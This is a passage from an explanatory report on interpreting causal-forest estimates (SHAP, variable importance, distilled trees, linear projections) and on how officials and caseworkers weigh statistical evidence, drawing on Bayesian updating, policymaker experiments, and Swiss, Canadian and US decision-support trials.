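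*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) describes another approach. It starts from a randomised experiment and makes the treatment depend on people's characteristics, as treatments usually do outside experiments. It also adds a fake treatment that depends on the same characteristics but does nothing, so any effect the fake treatment seems to have is a measure of bias. Random shuffling would have removed this bias along with the dependence. The fake treatment depends only on recorded characteristics, so this method can't measure the bias from ambition either.

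### What the explanation tools showed

Even if the estimates are right, an official cannot read a forest of 50,000 trees. Rehill and Biddle tried several tools for explaining how its estimates vary between people.

SHAP values divide one person's estimated effect among that person's characteristics, using a rule from game theory for sharing a pay-off among players. The rule adds the characteristics one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Suppose a year of education adds $6,000 for the average person, and the estimate becomes $7,000 for somebody known only to be a man, $8,000 for somebody known only to be middle-aged, and $11,000 for a middle-aged man. Being a man adds $1,000 if it comes first and $3,000 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, $2,000. Likewise, the SHAP value of being middle-aged is $3,000.

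In the Australian data, the SHAP values suggested that men gained more from education than women, middle-aged people more than the young or the old, and people whose parents had high-status jobs generally more than others. For one man born in 1963, the estimated effect was almost double the average, mainly because of his age and sex. Rehill and Biddle think this could help people find errors, because they can check whether the explanation of their own case makes sense. But each explanation covers only one person, and an official with thousands of them may miss the general pattern. SHAP values for the final forest also don't describe the preliminary models, where a poor fit could distort every estimate.

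SHAP values also may not suit causal forests at all. Rehill and Biddle had to compute them with a different software package and only 1,000 trees, so strictly speaking the values explain a different forest from the one that produced the $5,753. The underlying difficulty is how a causal forest combines its trees. Rehill and Biddle describe each estimate as a weighted average of effect scores, while Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, write it as a ratio. The numerator measures how closely treatment and outcome move together among similar people, and the denominator measures how much treatment varies among them. The software combines the numerators and denominators across trees before it divides. If one tree contributes 6/2 and another 4/4, averaging their separate answers gives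 2, but combining them first gives 10/6, or about 1.67. TreeSHAP, the fast way to compute SHAP values, needs a forest whose answer is the sum of its trees' separate answers, so analysts can't apply it directly to a causal forest.

Patinier and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the ratio within each tree and then averaging the results, which was about as accurate as the usual forest in their simulations. They then split the estimates into contributions from single characteristics and from pairs. In the invented example, this makes it easier to see that being both a man and middle-aged adds $2,000 more than the sum of the two separate contributions. SHAP values hide this by dividing the extra $2,000 between the two characteristics.

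Variable importance, a simpler tool, counts how often the trees split on each characteristic, giving each layer of a tree half the weight of the one above. In the Australian forest, date of birth accounted for 52.4% of the weighted splits, followed by sex with 8.3% and the country where the person last went to school with 7.1%. This suggests that age matters, but it doesn't show whether older people gain more or less, or by how much.

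A low count can also mislead. Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin came last, with an importance of 0.000. An official who concluded from this that Indigenous Australians gain as much from education as everyone else could be wrong, because the count favours characteristics with many possible values, such as a date, over yes-or-no characteristics, and a tree has few opportunities to split off a small group. Characteristics that carry similar information also share the splits. For example, in the appendix that lists years since full-time education, that variable leads with about 15% and date of birth has only 5%.

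Newer methods try to improve on the usual count. In data on people who gave up smoking, Patinier and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in the estimated effect on weight gain to starting weight. The usual count also ranked starting weight highly, but clearly understated its influence. Their method gives no measure of uncertainty, so with a small dataset it may pick out chance patterns. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2025) addresses that problem with a statistical test of whether a characteristic matters to the effect for anyone.

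### Simplifying the forest

Another option is to replace the forest with a model that a person can read in full, such as a single tree with a few yes-or-no questions. This would work if the tree gave similar estimates, but in the Australian study its estimates differed from those of the largest forest by more than 50% on average. The single tree's R-loss was only about 3% higher, which shows that the R-loss gives little guidance.

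Rehill and Biddle also tried a distilled tree, which is fitted to the forest's estimates. These contain much less noise than the raw data used to fit an ordinary tree. The distilled tree did about as well as a forest of 100 trees and removed roughly nine-tenths of the single tree's excess R-loss.

These comparisons measure how far estimates are from the largest forest's estimates, not from the true effects. Rehill and Biddle use that forest as their standard because nobody knows the true effects and because adding trees reduces the random variation that comes from growing only a limited number. Adding trees does not correct the error from leaving out a cause. If leaving out ambition inflates the forest's estimates, the estimates of a tree that reproduced them perfectly would be just as inflated.

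A tree that departs from the forest may even be more accurate. In *Distilling Interpretable Causal Trees from Causal Forests*, Rehill (2024) used simulated data, where the true effects are known. On the original data, the best distilled trees were generally more accurate than other single trees but less accurate than the full forest. When he added irrelevant and overlapping variables, which are common in real surveys, the distilled trees were more accurate than the forest in most cases. On real data, nobody could have told which of these results applied, because the R-loss favoured the wrong trees.

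A readable tree has its own risks. Rehill distilled one from an experiment with 419 voters in Miami, in which canvassers talked to some about transgender people and to the others about recycling. The tree showed a large improvement in attitudes among registered Democrats who had started with a low opinion of transgender people, but that group was small. In some datasets, a slight change would produce a tree with different questions, so he recommends looking at several good trees, which loses some of the simplicity of using one. *Splitting the Difference* (2026) proposes a new kind of forest meant to be easier to interpret, but it still assumes that the data include every cause that affects both treatment and outcome.

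The best linear projection, which fits a straight line to the effect scores, gave the most readable results. In this projection, a year of education adds $2,954 less for women than for men, $39 more for each additional point on a scale of the father's occupational status, and $7,255 more for people born in the Philippines. The effect falls by 13 cents for each day later a person was born, or about $475 a decade.

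The SHAP values suggested that the effect peaks in middle age, but the projection is a straight line and cannot show a peak. An official who saw only the projection would think that the oldest people gained most. Neither tool explains why age matters. Rehill and Biddle point out that education may bring in less money than it used to, or that younger people may not have had time to enjoy the full benefit. A survey from a single year cannot show which explanation is right.

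Patinier and colleagues measured how much such a projection can miss in three simulations where the effect depended on a combination of two characteristics. In the table, a score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average.

| How the effect varies | Projection's match with the forest | New method's match with the forest | Forest's match with the true effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
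| Exists only for people high on both characteristics | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Depends on the product of two related characteristics | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| The same, among 20 characteristics | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The middle row shows that a faithful explanation does not mean the model is good. The new method reproduced the forest almost exactly (0.96), but the forest captured only 40% of the variation in the true effects. An official with real data would see the 0.96 but could not know how much of the true variation the forest had missed.

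### What readers of published studies see

Most people who read a causal forest study never get to use these tools and see only what the researchers chose to publish. Rehill counted the ways the 133 papers presented their results, and many papers used more than one.

| Presentation | Papers | What a reader cannot tell from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph of effects across a chosen characteristic | 58 | Whether that characteristic matters, or another that goes with it |
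| Variable importance | 35 | Who gains more, and by how much |
| Histogram of individual estimates | 33 | Whether the spread is real or noise |
| Effects by group, from lowest to highest estimate | 26 | Why the groups differ |
| Single tree | 15 | Whether slightly different data would give another tree |
| Best linear projection | 12 | Whether effects follow a curve or depend on combinations |
| SHAP values | 6 | Whether the method suits a causal forest |

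The published histogram can mislead. Suppose a training course shortens unemployment by exactly 1.5 months for everybody, but each individual estimate contains random error of about a month in either direction. The histogram will show a wide range of effects, and the course will appear to have harmed about one person in fifteen. An official might then try to identify such people and keep them off the course, even though it harms nobody.

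Rehill points out that several of the most common presentations include no measure of uncertainty, and that many of the studies used small samples. Researchers may also notice a chance pattern in a graph and then test for it in the same data, which makes it look better established than it is. He suggests testing whether effects vary at all before asking for whom they vary. Seven papers mistakenly fitted a straight line to the forest's estimates instead of to the effect scores, which can bias the slopes and probably makes them look too certain.

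Basic facts were also often missing. Of the 133 papers, 54 did not name the software and 69 did not give the number of trees. An outsider who wanted to repeat one of these analyses would first have to write to the researchers.

### Faults outside the model

Inspection helps only if a mistake is visible in the model, its variables or its data. An evaluation of the training course could go wrong in the following ways.

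| Mistake | Would inspection find it? |
| --- | --- |
| Analysts treat people's current job as part of their background | Yes, from the list of variables |
| Every young graduate took the course, so there is nobody to compare them with | Yes, from a plot of the chance of treatment |
| The preliminary models fit badly | Often, from placebo tests |
| The effect peaks in middle age, but the official sees a straight line | Yes, if somebody plots the estimates by age |
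| Caseworkers chose motivated clients, and nobody recorded motivation | No, though sensitivity analysis shows how much it would have to matter |
| Men and women took different courses under the same name | Only if the records say which course each person took |
| The official reads a difference between groups as its cause | No |

The last mistake is easy to make even when the model is right and the data come from an experiment. Suppose a government could assign extra years of school by lottery, and men gained more from them than women. The lottery would show that schooling caused the gains, but not that being a man caused the larger gain, because it did not assign sex. Men and women go into different occupations and take different amounts of time away from work, and either could produce the gap. For this reason, Rehill and Biddle warn that explanations of why effects differ are not strictly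 causal.

Inspection is of limited use to the people a decision affects. If the ministry closes the course to people like A, A could ask for the variables and the SHAP values and might learn that age drove the estimate, but could not learn whether the estimate is less reliable for people like A than for others, because a missing cause distorts the results in ways nobody can trace to one person. As Rehill and Biddle point out, SHAP values also cannot show how the official used the estimate. The official may have relied on it heavily or decided before reading it.

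## How do policymakers weigh a causal estimate against what they already believe?

Officials usually have an opinion of a training course before they read an evaluation of it, from earlier studies, colleagues or people who took the course. To judge whether an official gave the new estimate too much or too little weight, an auditor needs some idea of the right weight, and statisticians have a standard answer for simple cases.

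### How far a belief should move

Bayesian updating, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, combines an old belief (the prior) with new evidence according to how precise each one is. If the uncertainty in both follows a bell curve, the rule is:

new belief = old belief + k × (estimate − old belief)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + estimate variance)

The prior variance is the square of the belief's standard deviation, and the estimate variance is the square of the estimate's standard error. The official ignores the study if k is 0 and adopts its result if k is 1.

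Suppose an official believes that the course raises the share of people in work a year later by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3. An evaluation then estimates the effect at 2 points.

| Standard error of the estimate | k | New belief | Standard deviation of the new belief | New belief if k is always 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
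| 6 | 9 / (9 + 36) = 0.2 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 6 |

The last column describes an official who ignores precision and always moves their belief halfway to the study's estimate. If the course is worth its cost only when it adds at least 5 points, the Bayesian official closes it after the precise study and keeps it after the imprecise one. The official who ignores precision keeps it both times. An auditor who looked only at the decisions made after the imprecise study would see no difference between the two officials.

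The same causal model can estimate both the average effect and the effect for a small group, but the group estimate is less precise. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so if the average effect has a standard error of 1, the estimate for a group that makes up a thirty-sixth of the sample has a standard error of about 6. Analysts use causal forests to estimate effects for groups like this, and officials should treat these estimates with the most caution.

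The formula does not determine what an official should believe before seeing a study. An official whose prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 3 gets a k of 0.2 even for the precise study (0.25 / 1.25), and ends up at 8.4. This official applied the formula correctly and barely changed their estimate, so any fault lies in how certain they were beforehand.

### Experiments on updating

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) measured how certain people were as well as how their beliefs changed. The survey covered 400 people at impact evaluation workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, at the two banks' headquarters and by video. About a fifth were government officials. The rest were split roughly equally between researchers and staff of the banks and other aid organisations.

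Each person considered a hypothetical programme to raise school enrolment from 90%, such as cash payments to families who send their children to school. They used sliders to spread probability over a range of possible effects, which gave a mean and a variance for each belief. They then saw invented results from two studies, one of which was an outlier two points above or below their own mean. Vivalt and Coville randomly chose the outlier's direction and whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Finally, people set the sliders again, and the researchers calculated each person's k from the change.

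Officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. As a group, the officials' expectations resembled the results of 36 real studies of cash transfers, so they were not obviously too high. Their certainty is harder to defend because those results varied a lot.

People moved further towards better-than-expected results than towards worse-than-expected ones, a bias called asymmetric optimism. When Vivalt and Coville included everyone with a k between −0.5 and 1.5, k was about 0.17 higher for good news. When they included only people with a k between 0 and 1, the difference was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

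They also looked for variance neglect, in which people respond too little to the width of the interval, so that imprecise results move them too much and precise results too little. The evidence for this was weaker, and only one of three tests gave a significant result. Many people did not follow anything like the formula. Only 55% of the values of k were between 0 and 1, so many people moved away from the evidence or overshot it.

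Vivalt and Coville then simulated how these biases would affect a typical respondent who read six studies. This person would expect a programme to add 4.5 points, almost 10% more than the 4.1 a Bayesian with the same prior would expect. The person's 95% interval would be 2.2 points wide, 31% narrower than the Bayesian's 3.2. No one in the experiment read six studies, and different priors or studies would give different figures. The biases did not differ significantly between officials, aid staff and researchers, but the sample included so few officials that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

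People gave more weight to precision when they divided money. In another part of the survey, 308 people split funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Raising the estimates for cash transfers by one point increased their share by 7.1 percentage points. Widening the intervals cut that share by 8.4 percentage points and increased the share for further research by 5.7. Officials who are unsure can often ask for more evidence, but the updating formula doesn't include that option.

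How a report expresses precision may also matter. In a follow-up experiment, 877 online workers said how many tokens they would pay for a study result that could help them guess a programme's effect and win a bonus. Vivalt and Coville compared these offers with what the result would be worth to a Bayesian.

| How people learned the study's precision | Tokens for the most precise study | Tokens for the least precise study |
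| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to a Bayesian | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

The workers distinguished between good and poor studies about twice as sharply when they saw sample sizes, though still far less than they should have. They also offered more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, even though the two contain the same information. Nobody has shown that officials would react the same way, but an analyst could easily print the number of people in each group next to its estimated effect.

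### Mayors and sample size

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, nearly half of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. Most then learned the result of a real randomised trial, along with its location and sample size, and answered again. On average, these officials gave about two-thirds of the weight to their old belief and one-third to the study. About 28% did not change their answer, although they could answer only in fairly large steps, which would hide small changes.

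Because Hjort and colleagues did not ask how certain people were, they could not calculate the right k for anyone. They could still check whether people responded enough to sample size. The formula for k implies that:

k / (1 − k) = prior variance / estimate variance

The variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of people in the study. The officials received their trials at random, so their priors were the same on average, and the ratio on the left should grow in proportion to the sample size.

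| Trials compared | Ratio of sample sizes | Ratio of the weights officials gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colombia (1,420 children) and Jamaica (130) | 10.9 | 1.8 |
| Several US states (4,667) and Michigan (123) | 37.9 | 5.4 |

The officials gave more weight to larger trials, but the difference was much smaller than the formula implies. Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether the officials trusted the small trials too much or the large ones too little. The calculation also assumes that only sample size affects a trial's precision. A mayor who doubts that any foreign result will hold in Brazil has a good reason to treat large and small foreign trials more alike, so some of the apparent neglect of sample size may be sound judgement.

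Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the officials responded more to good news than to bad, so it is still unclear whether policymakers show asymmetric optimism. Vivalt and Coville invented results to fit each person's prior, whereas the Brazilian officials saw four real results, in which the larger trials happened to have smaller effects. Participants in both experiments gave too little weight to the precision of the results.

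Changing policymakers' beliefs can change their decisions. In a second experiment with 1,818 mayors, Hjort and colleagues invited a random half to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the probability that a municipality used such reminders by 10 percentage points, from 32% in the group that received no invitation. But letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. The evidence on larger decisions is less encouraging. VoxDev describes research by Michelle Rao that found no overall relationship between evaluation results and what governments went on to spend.

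### When a large effect makes a study look better

In the formula, the size of an estimate and its reliability are separate. American local officials seem to mix them up. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (*What policymakers want*, 2026) showed 1,713 local government employees and elected officials pairs of imaginary programmes, each with a table of up to 15 facts about the programme and its evaluation. The researchers varied the facts at random to measure how much each one changed the chance that somebody would recommend the programme.

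| Change in the table | Change in the chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 (not statistically significant) |

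The officials gave as much weight to a large effect from a focus group as to one from an experiment, even though a focus group is a guided discussion and can't show what would have happened to the participants without the programme. Because no software can check a study's design, it is important that readers do, and most of these officials apparently did not.

Spohn and colleagues found a possible reason. People rated the evidence for a programme as more trustworthy when its effect was large, although nothing else in the table had changed. In terms of the formula, a large estimate increased k, which it should not do. If anything, a very large effect from a small study is a reason for suspicion because, as Vivalt and Coville point out, small studies are more likely to produce exaggerated estimates. People were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme when its large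 effect appeared as a percentage change than when it appeared in percentage points. For example, a fall in evictions from 6% to 3% is a cut of 50% or of 3 percentage points.

The programmes were fictional, and only 0.7% of the people who received the survey answered it. But those who answered were probably more interested in research than their colleagues, so they would probably be more attentive to method.

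Effect size can be the most important line in the table while officials remain poor at telling a good programme from one that is twice as good. Toma and Bell asked US policymakers to put a value on programmes with different impacts. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* gives their sensitivity as 0.33, on a scale where 1 means that the value rises in proportion to the impact. Doubling a programme's impact therefore raised its value by only about a quarter:

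2^0.33 ≈ 1.26

Members of the public had a sensitivity of 0.21. Policymakers who said they had experience with evaluations were no more sensitive than those without it. Toma and Bell also tested two aids, one showing programmes side by side and the other combining several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. With these aids, the policymakers' sensitivity rose by about 0.20, so that doubling a programme's impact raised the value they gave it by about 44%. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the information is hard to process, which an analyst can help to fix.

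### Local knowledge against formal evidence

Officials also hear from people who know the place. To measure how much this advice influences decisions, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked government officials and aid staff to choose repeatedly between two imaginary programmes to raise school enrolment. Each programme came with a study, and the studies varied in method, location, estimated effect and precision. A local expert also recommended some of the programmes.

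The choices show how much estimated effect people would give up for each feature. For example, a recommendation counts for as much as five extra points of estimated effect if both raise the odds of choosing a programme equally. *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025) reports results for 156 people from five workshops.

| Feature | Government officials | Aid staff | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
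| Study from the same country instead of another region | 5.8 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Randomised experiment instead of an observational study | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Recommendation from a local expert | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Confidence interval of ±1 point instead of ±10 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

These are large amounts. The median effect of 36 cash transfer programmes on enrolment was 5.1 points, so the officials would give up an enrolment gain about as large as a typical programme's in exchange for a local expert's approval.

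The officials' figures are uncertain, however, and none of the four is significant at the 5% level. The figure for the expert's recommendation has a standard error of 2.84 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 10.6. The estimate for an experiment is slightly higher than the one for an expert, so the data do not show that officials value an expert more. The results for the two groups together are less uncertain, and there the preference for a study from the same country is the largest of the four.

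Officials would give up little for a precise estimate, which fits the experiments on updating. In *How much do policymakers and policy practitioners weigh context and local expertise*, Vivalt adds that statistical significance seemed to explain most of the preference for large effects and narrow intervals, though the experiment could measure this only crudely. If this is right, people are using significance as a threshold, and a result that just misses it may count for almost nothing even though it would still get some weight under the formula.

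Other American evidence is partly consistent with this. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found that state and local education officials prefer larger studies and studies from places like their own, whereas Spohn and colleagues found that sample size and location made little difference. Nakajima asked people to choose between studies, while Spohn and colleagues asked them to choose between programmes, so officials may know what a good study looks like without using that knowledge to choose a programme.

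### When is it right to prefer local knowledge?

Preferring a local study is often sound. A standard error measures only how much the result would vary if researchers repeated the study in the same setting. An official who wants to use a foreign result also has to allow for differences between settings, by adding their variance to that of the estimate. Take the official who expects 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and suppose that the course's true effect varies between countries with a standard deviation of 4. A foreign study with a standard error of 1 then has a total variance of 1 + 16 = 17:

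k = 9 / (9 + 17) ≈ 0.35

The official should move from 10 to about 7.2, not to 2.8. A much smaller local study, with a standard error of 3, would have a k of 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5 and should get more weight. The same arithmetic applies when an official suspects that a study left out an important cause, such as motivation, but doesn't know whether the omission made the estimate too high or too low.

Results vary a great deal between settings. According to Vivalt, the average effect of a type of programme correctly predicts the direction of another study's result only about 60% of the time. An official may therefore be right to give little weight to an estimate from another country.

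A local expert's recommendation is harder to assess because it doesn't come with a standard error. Vivalt and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how well local experts forecast the effects of programmes. In *Culture, Policy, and Economic Development*, Bau, Lowes and Montero (2025) found that World Bank projects were less successful when the manager's background did not match the project's location. This evidence is indirect and correlational, but it suggests that local knowledge can be useful.

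Expert judgement is most useful when the expert knows a fact that the study could not contain. The manager of a job centre may know that the factory that hired most of last year's trainees is about to close, or that caseworkers gave places on the course to their keenest clients. Either fact should change how an official reads the estimate, and an auditor can check whether the fact is true.

A manager who recommends the course because most trainees found jobs is making a weaker argument, because those trainees might have found jobs anyway. The same is true of an expert with thirty years of success stories. A recommendation can also repeat evidence the official already has. If the expert is only relying on the same evaluation, an official who counts both the evaluation and the advice counts one study twice.

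People's existing beliefs can also make causal information less useful to them. In experiments by Zheng, Marsh, Nickerson and Kleinberg (2020), people used a causal explanation well in unfamiliar situations, but in everyday matters, where they already had beliefs, it could lead them to worse choices than no information at all. The participants were ordinary people, not officials, so the result only suggests a risk for policymakers. That risk could arise when officials judge a policy their office has run for years, since they are familiar with it too.

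An auditor learns more from an official's reason for departing from an estimate than from the size of the departure. Someone can verify reasons such as "the factory is closing" or "the study comes from a country with a different school system". If the official says "I know this course works", that is only a prior, and it is useful to ask how the official came to know it.

### How a forecast can mislead a rational person

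Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) show in *2-Step Agent* that even a person who weighs evidence correctly, following Bayes' rule, can end up worse off with a predictive system than without one. In their model, the person first uses a forecast to update beliefs about the world, including how well a treatment works, and then uses those beliefs to choose a treatment.

The first step is difficult because the doctor can't tell from the forecast what treatment it is based on. Suppose a system predicts that a cancer patient will live for two months. If the system was trained on patients who received very little treatment, heavy treatment might help this one. If it was trained on patients who received the heaviest treatment available, more may only add to the patient's suffering. The same forecast can therefore support a decision for or against more treatment, depending on how the doctor believes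 the earlier patients were treated.

A simplified version of their main simulation shows how the harm arises. An 80 kg patient would live 4 months without treatment, and each unit of a drug adds one month. Such patients received 12 units on average in the past, so the system correctly predicts 4 + 12 = 16 months. The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units, and gives the higher dose only if it adds more than 5 months.

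A doctor who knows about the 12 units can work out the drug's effect from the forecast:

(16 − 4) / 12 = 1 month per unit

The higher dose adds ten months, so the doctor gives it and the patient lives for 24 months. Now take a doctor who also starts out believing, correctly, that each unit adds about a month, but who wrongly thinks that past patients received 25 units:

(16 − 4) / 25 = 0.48 months per unit

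By this calculation, the higher dose adds only 4.8 months, so the doctor chooses the lower one and the patient lives for 14 months. Without the forecast, the doctor would have kept the original belief and given 20 units, and the patient would have lived ten months longer. The patient lost those months because the doctor was wrong about one fact, even though the forecast and the reasoning were correct.

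The forecast can also help. Nyberg and colleagues found that when the doctor was wrong only about the drug itself, learning from the forecast largely corrected the mistake and led to better treatment. They suggest that, before introducing a system, an organisation could ask its users what they believe about the old data, simulate their decisions with and without the forecasts, and train those whose decisions get worse with them. This assumes that people update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule, which the experiments with officials give some reason to doubt.

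Nyberg and colleagues simulated only forecasts and left causal models for later work. A causal estimate removes part of the danger because it measures the effect directly, so nobody has to infer it from a forecast. But an official can still misunderstand what the study compared. Suppose the official rightly believes that the training course adds 10 points compared with no help. In the evaluation, everyone who missed the course went to a job-search workshop instead, which adds 8 points. The study therefore correctly finds that the course adds 2 points more than the workshop, with a standard error of 1. If the official doesn't know about the workshop, they apply the formula, lower their estimate from 10 to 2.8, and close the course in a district that has no workshop, where jobseekers lose the full 10 points.

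The estimate is right, so testing the causal forest would not reveal this mistake. An auditor would have to find out what the official thought the 2 points meant, which is much easier if the official wrote down their beliefs about the course before seeing the estimate.

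## What do caseworkers do with statistical advice they are free to ignore?

Most of the experiments on how officials weigh evidence asked about imaginary programmes, but in two Swiss field experiments, caseworkers received statistical advice about real clients and were free to ignore it. In 2005, caseworkers with access to causal estimates made the same choices as colleagues without it. In 2013 and 2014, caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg saw forecasts of how long their clients would be unemployed. The aim was to direct help to people at risk of long unemployment, but the caseworkers gave extra attention to clients who were expected to be unemployed only briefly.

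### Causal estimates for each client

A Swiss caseworker can send a client to a course or a temporary work programme, and a client who refuses can lose benefits. By the early 2000s, several evaluations had found that these programmes had modest or negative effects. Behncke and colleagues cite studies suggesting that caseworkers chose programmes no better than a lottery would have. The Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs wanted to keep the programmes but assign them to people who would benefit, so it tested Statistically Assisted Programme Selection (SAPS) in 21 employment offices.

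SAPS used the records of 460,442 people who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003, with employment histories going back to 1990. For each current client, it estimated how many of the next twelve months the person would spend in stable employment after starting each type of programme now. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. The system updated its estimates every two weeks. Behncke and colleagues give this example of what a caseworker might see for one client:

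| Option | Expected months in stable employment |
| --- | --- |
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer course | 6.1 |
| Further training in the client's occupation | 5.7 |
| Language course | 4.1 |
| Temporary employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job-search or personality course | 2.7 |

The differences between the rows are estimated treatment effects. For instance, the computer course gives this client an estimated 0.6 fewer months of stable work than waiting (6.1 − 6.7). That difference was too uncertain to rule out the computer course as the best choice, so the screen marked both options in green. It marked the worst options in red. For some clients every option was green, which meant that the data could not distinguish between the options. The instructions were to choose a green option, with a slight preference for the one with the highest number. The colors let caseworkers see how precise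 the estimates were without having to understand standard errors.

Behncke and colleagues randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to SAPS and left 137 without it. They randomised caseworkers rather than clients because a caseworker who saw estimates for some clients might apply the lessons to the rest. They excluded managers, specialists and anyone who had already refused to take part, so the participants were probably more willing than the average caseworker. After a one-hour introduction, caseworkers with access could look up any of their clients on a website. The trial ran from May or June to December 2005 and covered 18,713 jobseekers whose caseworkers had access and 16,677 whose caseworkers did not.

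Many caseworkers hardly used the website. In Geneva they almost never opened it, and the two groups there were not comparable, so Behncke and colleagues mostly left Geneva out of their analysis. Elsewhere, caseworkers looked up the estimates at least once for 37% of clients, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any.

SAPS also calculated estimates for the clients of caseworkers without access, but showed those estimates to no one. This let Behncke and colleagues count how often caseworkers made the recommended choice without seeing the recommendation. They compared SAPS's first recommendation for each client with what the caseworker did in the next 90 days.

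| The caseworker's choice was | With access to SAPS | Without access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The option with the highest estimate | 12% | 12% |
| Any of the options marked as best | 29% | 29% |

In most regions SAPS compared seven options, so picking one at random would have matched the top recommendation about 14% of the time.

The estimates might still have influenced caseworkers when they did look. Comparing the clients they looked up with the others would not settle this, because caseworkers chose whom to look up, and more often chose people who had been unemployed several times. The lottery offers a way round the problem. If access mattered only to clients whose estimates the caseworker opened, then:

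effect of opening the estimates = (match rate with access − match rate without) / share of clients looked up

With the figures above, this is (0.12 − 0.12) / 0.37 = 0. If opening the estimates had made a match 20 percentage points more likely, the match rate would have been 7.4 points higher among caseworkers with access (0.37 × 20). Behncke and colleagues found no consistent effect when they allowed for other differences between clients and tried looser definitions of a match that gave caseworkers more than a year to act. They also found no clear effect on employment, as expected given that access did not change the choice of programmes.

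### Why did the caseworkers not follow the estimates?

Behncke and colleagues could rule out the explanation that the caseworkers already agreed with SAPS. Depending on the region, SAPS ranked "no programme for now" first for 7–23% of clients, while caseworkers never assigned a programme to 59–70%.

Behncke and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Caseworkers may have been confident that their own judgement was better. They may also have feared that a successful trial would lead the government to introduce the system nationwide and make its recommendations more binding. The trial recorded what caseworkers opened and chose, but not why, so it cannot separate these explanations.

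Caseworkers may also have wanted something different from what SAPS measured. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, around 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal was to improve the client's personal situation, 35% said lasting employment and 25% said a quick return to work, which Swiss law emphasises. SAPS counted months of stable employment, excluding jobs of less than three months, and ignored what each programme cost. A caseworker who refused to spend thousands of francs on a course that would add two weeks of work may have made a sensible decision, even though the trial recorded it as a failure to follow advice.

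The trial does not show that the advice was good either. Access to SAPS did not change who went on which programme, so the trial provided no randomised comparison between people who received the recommended programme and similar people who did not. Caseworkers also knew things about their clients' motivation and personality that were not in the records. The developers limited SAPS to people aged 25 to 55, partly because the records said too little about the work history of younger people and the health of older ones.

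Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers a bonus for following the recommendations during a pilot. This would make it possible to test the recommendations, but it would also make the model's power over decisions more direct. Caseworkers who lose a bonus by disagreeing have less reason to use what they know about a client, so the model would need more of the checks that apply to an automated system.

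### Two systems that offices abandoned

Canada had tried to build a similar system in the 1990s. Colpitts (2002), in *Targeting Reemployment Services in Canada*, describes the Service and Outcome Measurement System (SOMS), which his own department developed. A caseworker would enter a client's social insurance number and press a button labelled "What Works Best Solution" to see which of about 25 services would help that client most.

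The department tested a prototype with staff while the federal government was cutting 25,000 jobs, 5,000 of them in the department. Most participants could imagine working with a refined version. About 5% objected to the approach on principle, and about 33% feared it would replace them. These fears had little to do with the statistics, and a more accurate model might have made them worse.

The statistics were poor too. Early models recommended the same service to as many as 70% of clients, and the recommendation depended on whether the model estimated earnings, employment or benefit savings. Later models distinguished better between services, but their estimates were still too imprecise to show which was best. Inspecting the model would have revealed these faults. By early 2000 the developers had made the estimates much more precise, but that May the department erased the database after Canada's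 privacy commissioner raised concerns about how much personal information it held.

Two career centres in the US state of Georgia piloted a Frontline Decision Support System in the early 2000s. It advised staff and jobseekers on job prospects and on which services were likely to help. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Frontline Decision Support System (FDSS) prototype deployed*, the state delayed wider testing when a recession brought a surge in benefit claims while staff were struggling with new computer systems. New senior managers then changed the department's priorities and suspended the project. No one evaluated its effect on jobseekers.

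### Forecasts in Fribourg

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a trial in which caseworkers could not avoid the advice as easily. The Fribourg system was a profiling tool like the American one, but it triggered no action by itself. It predicted how many days each new jobseeker would be unemployed and displayed the result on a "barometer" with coloured risk categories.

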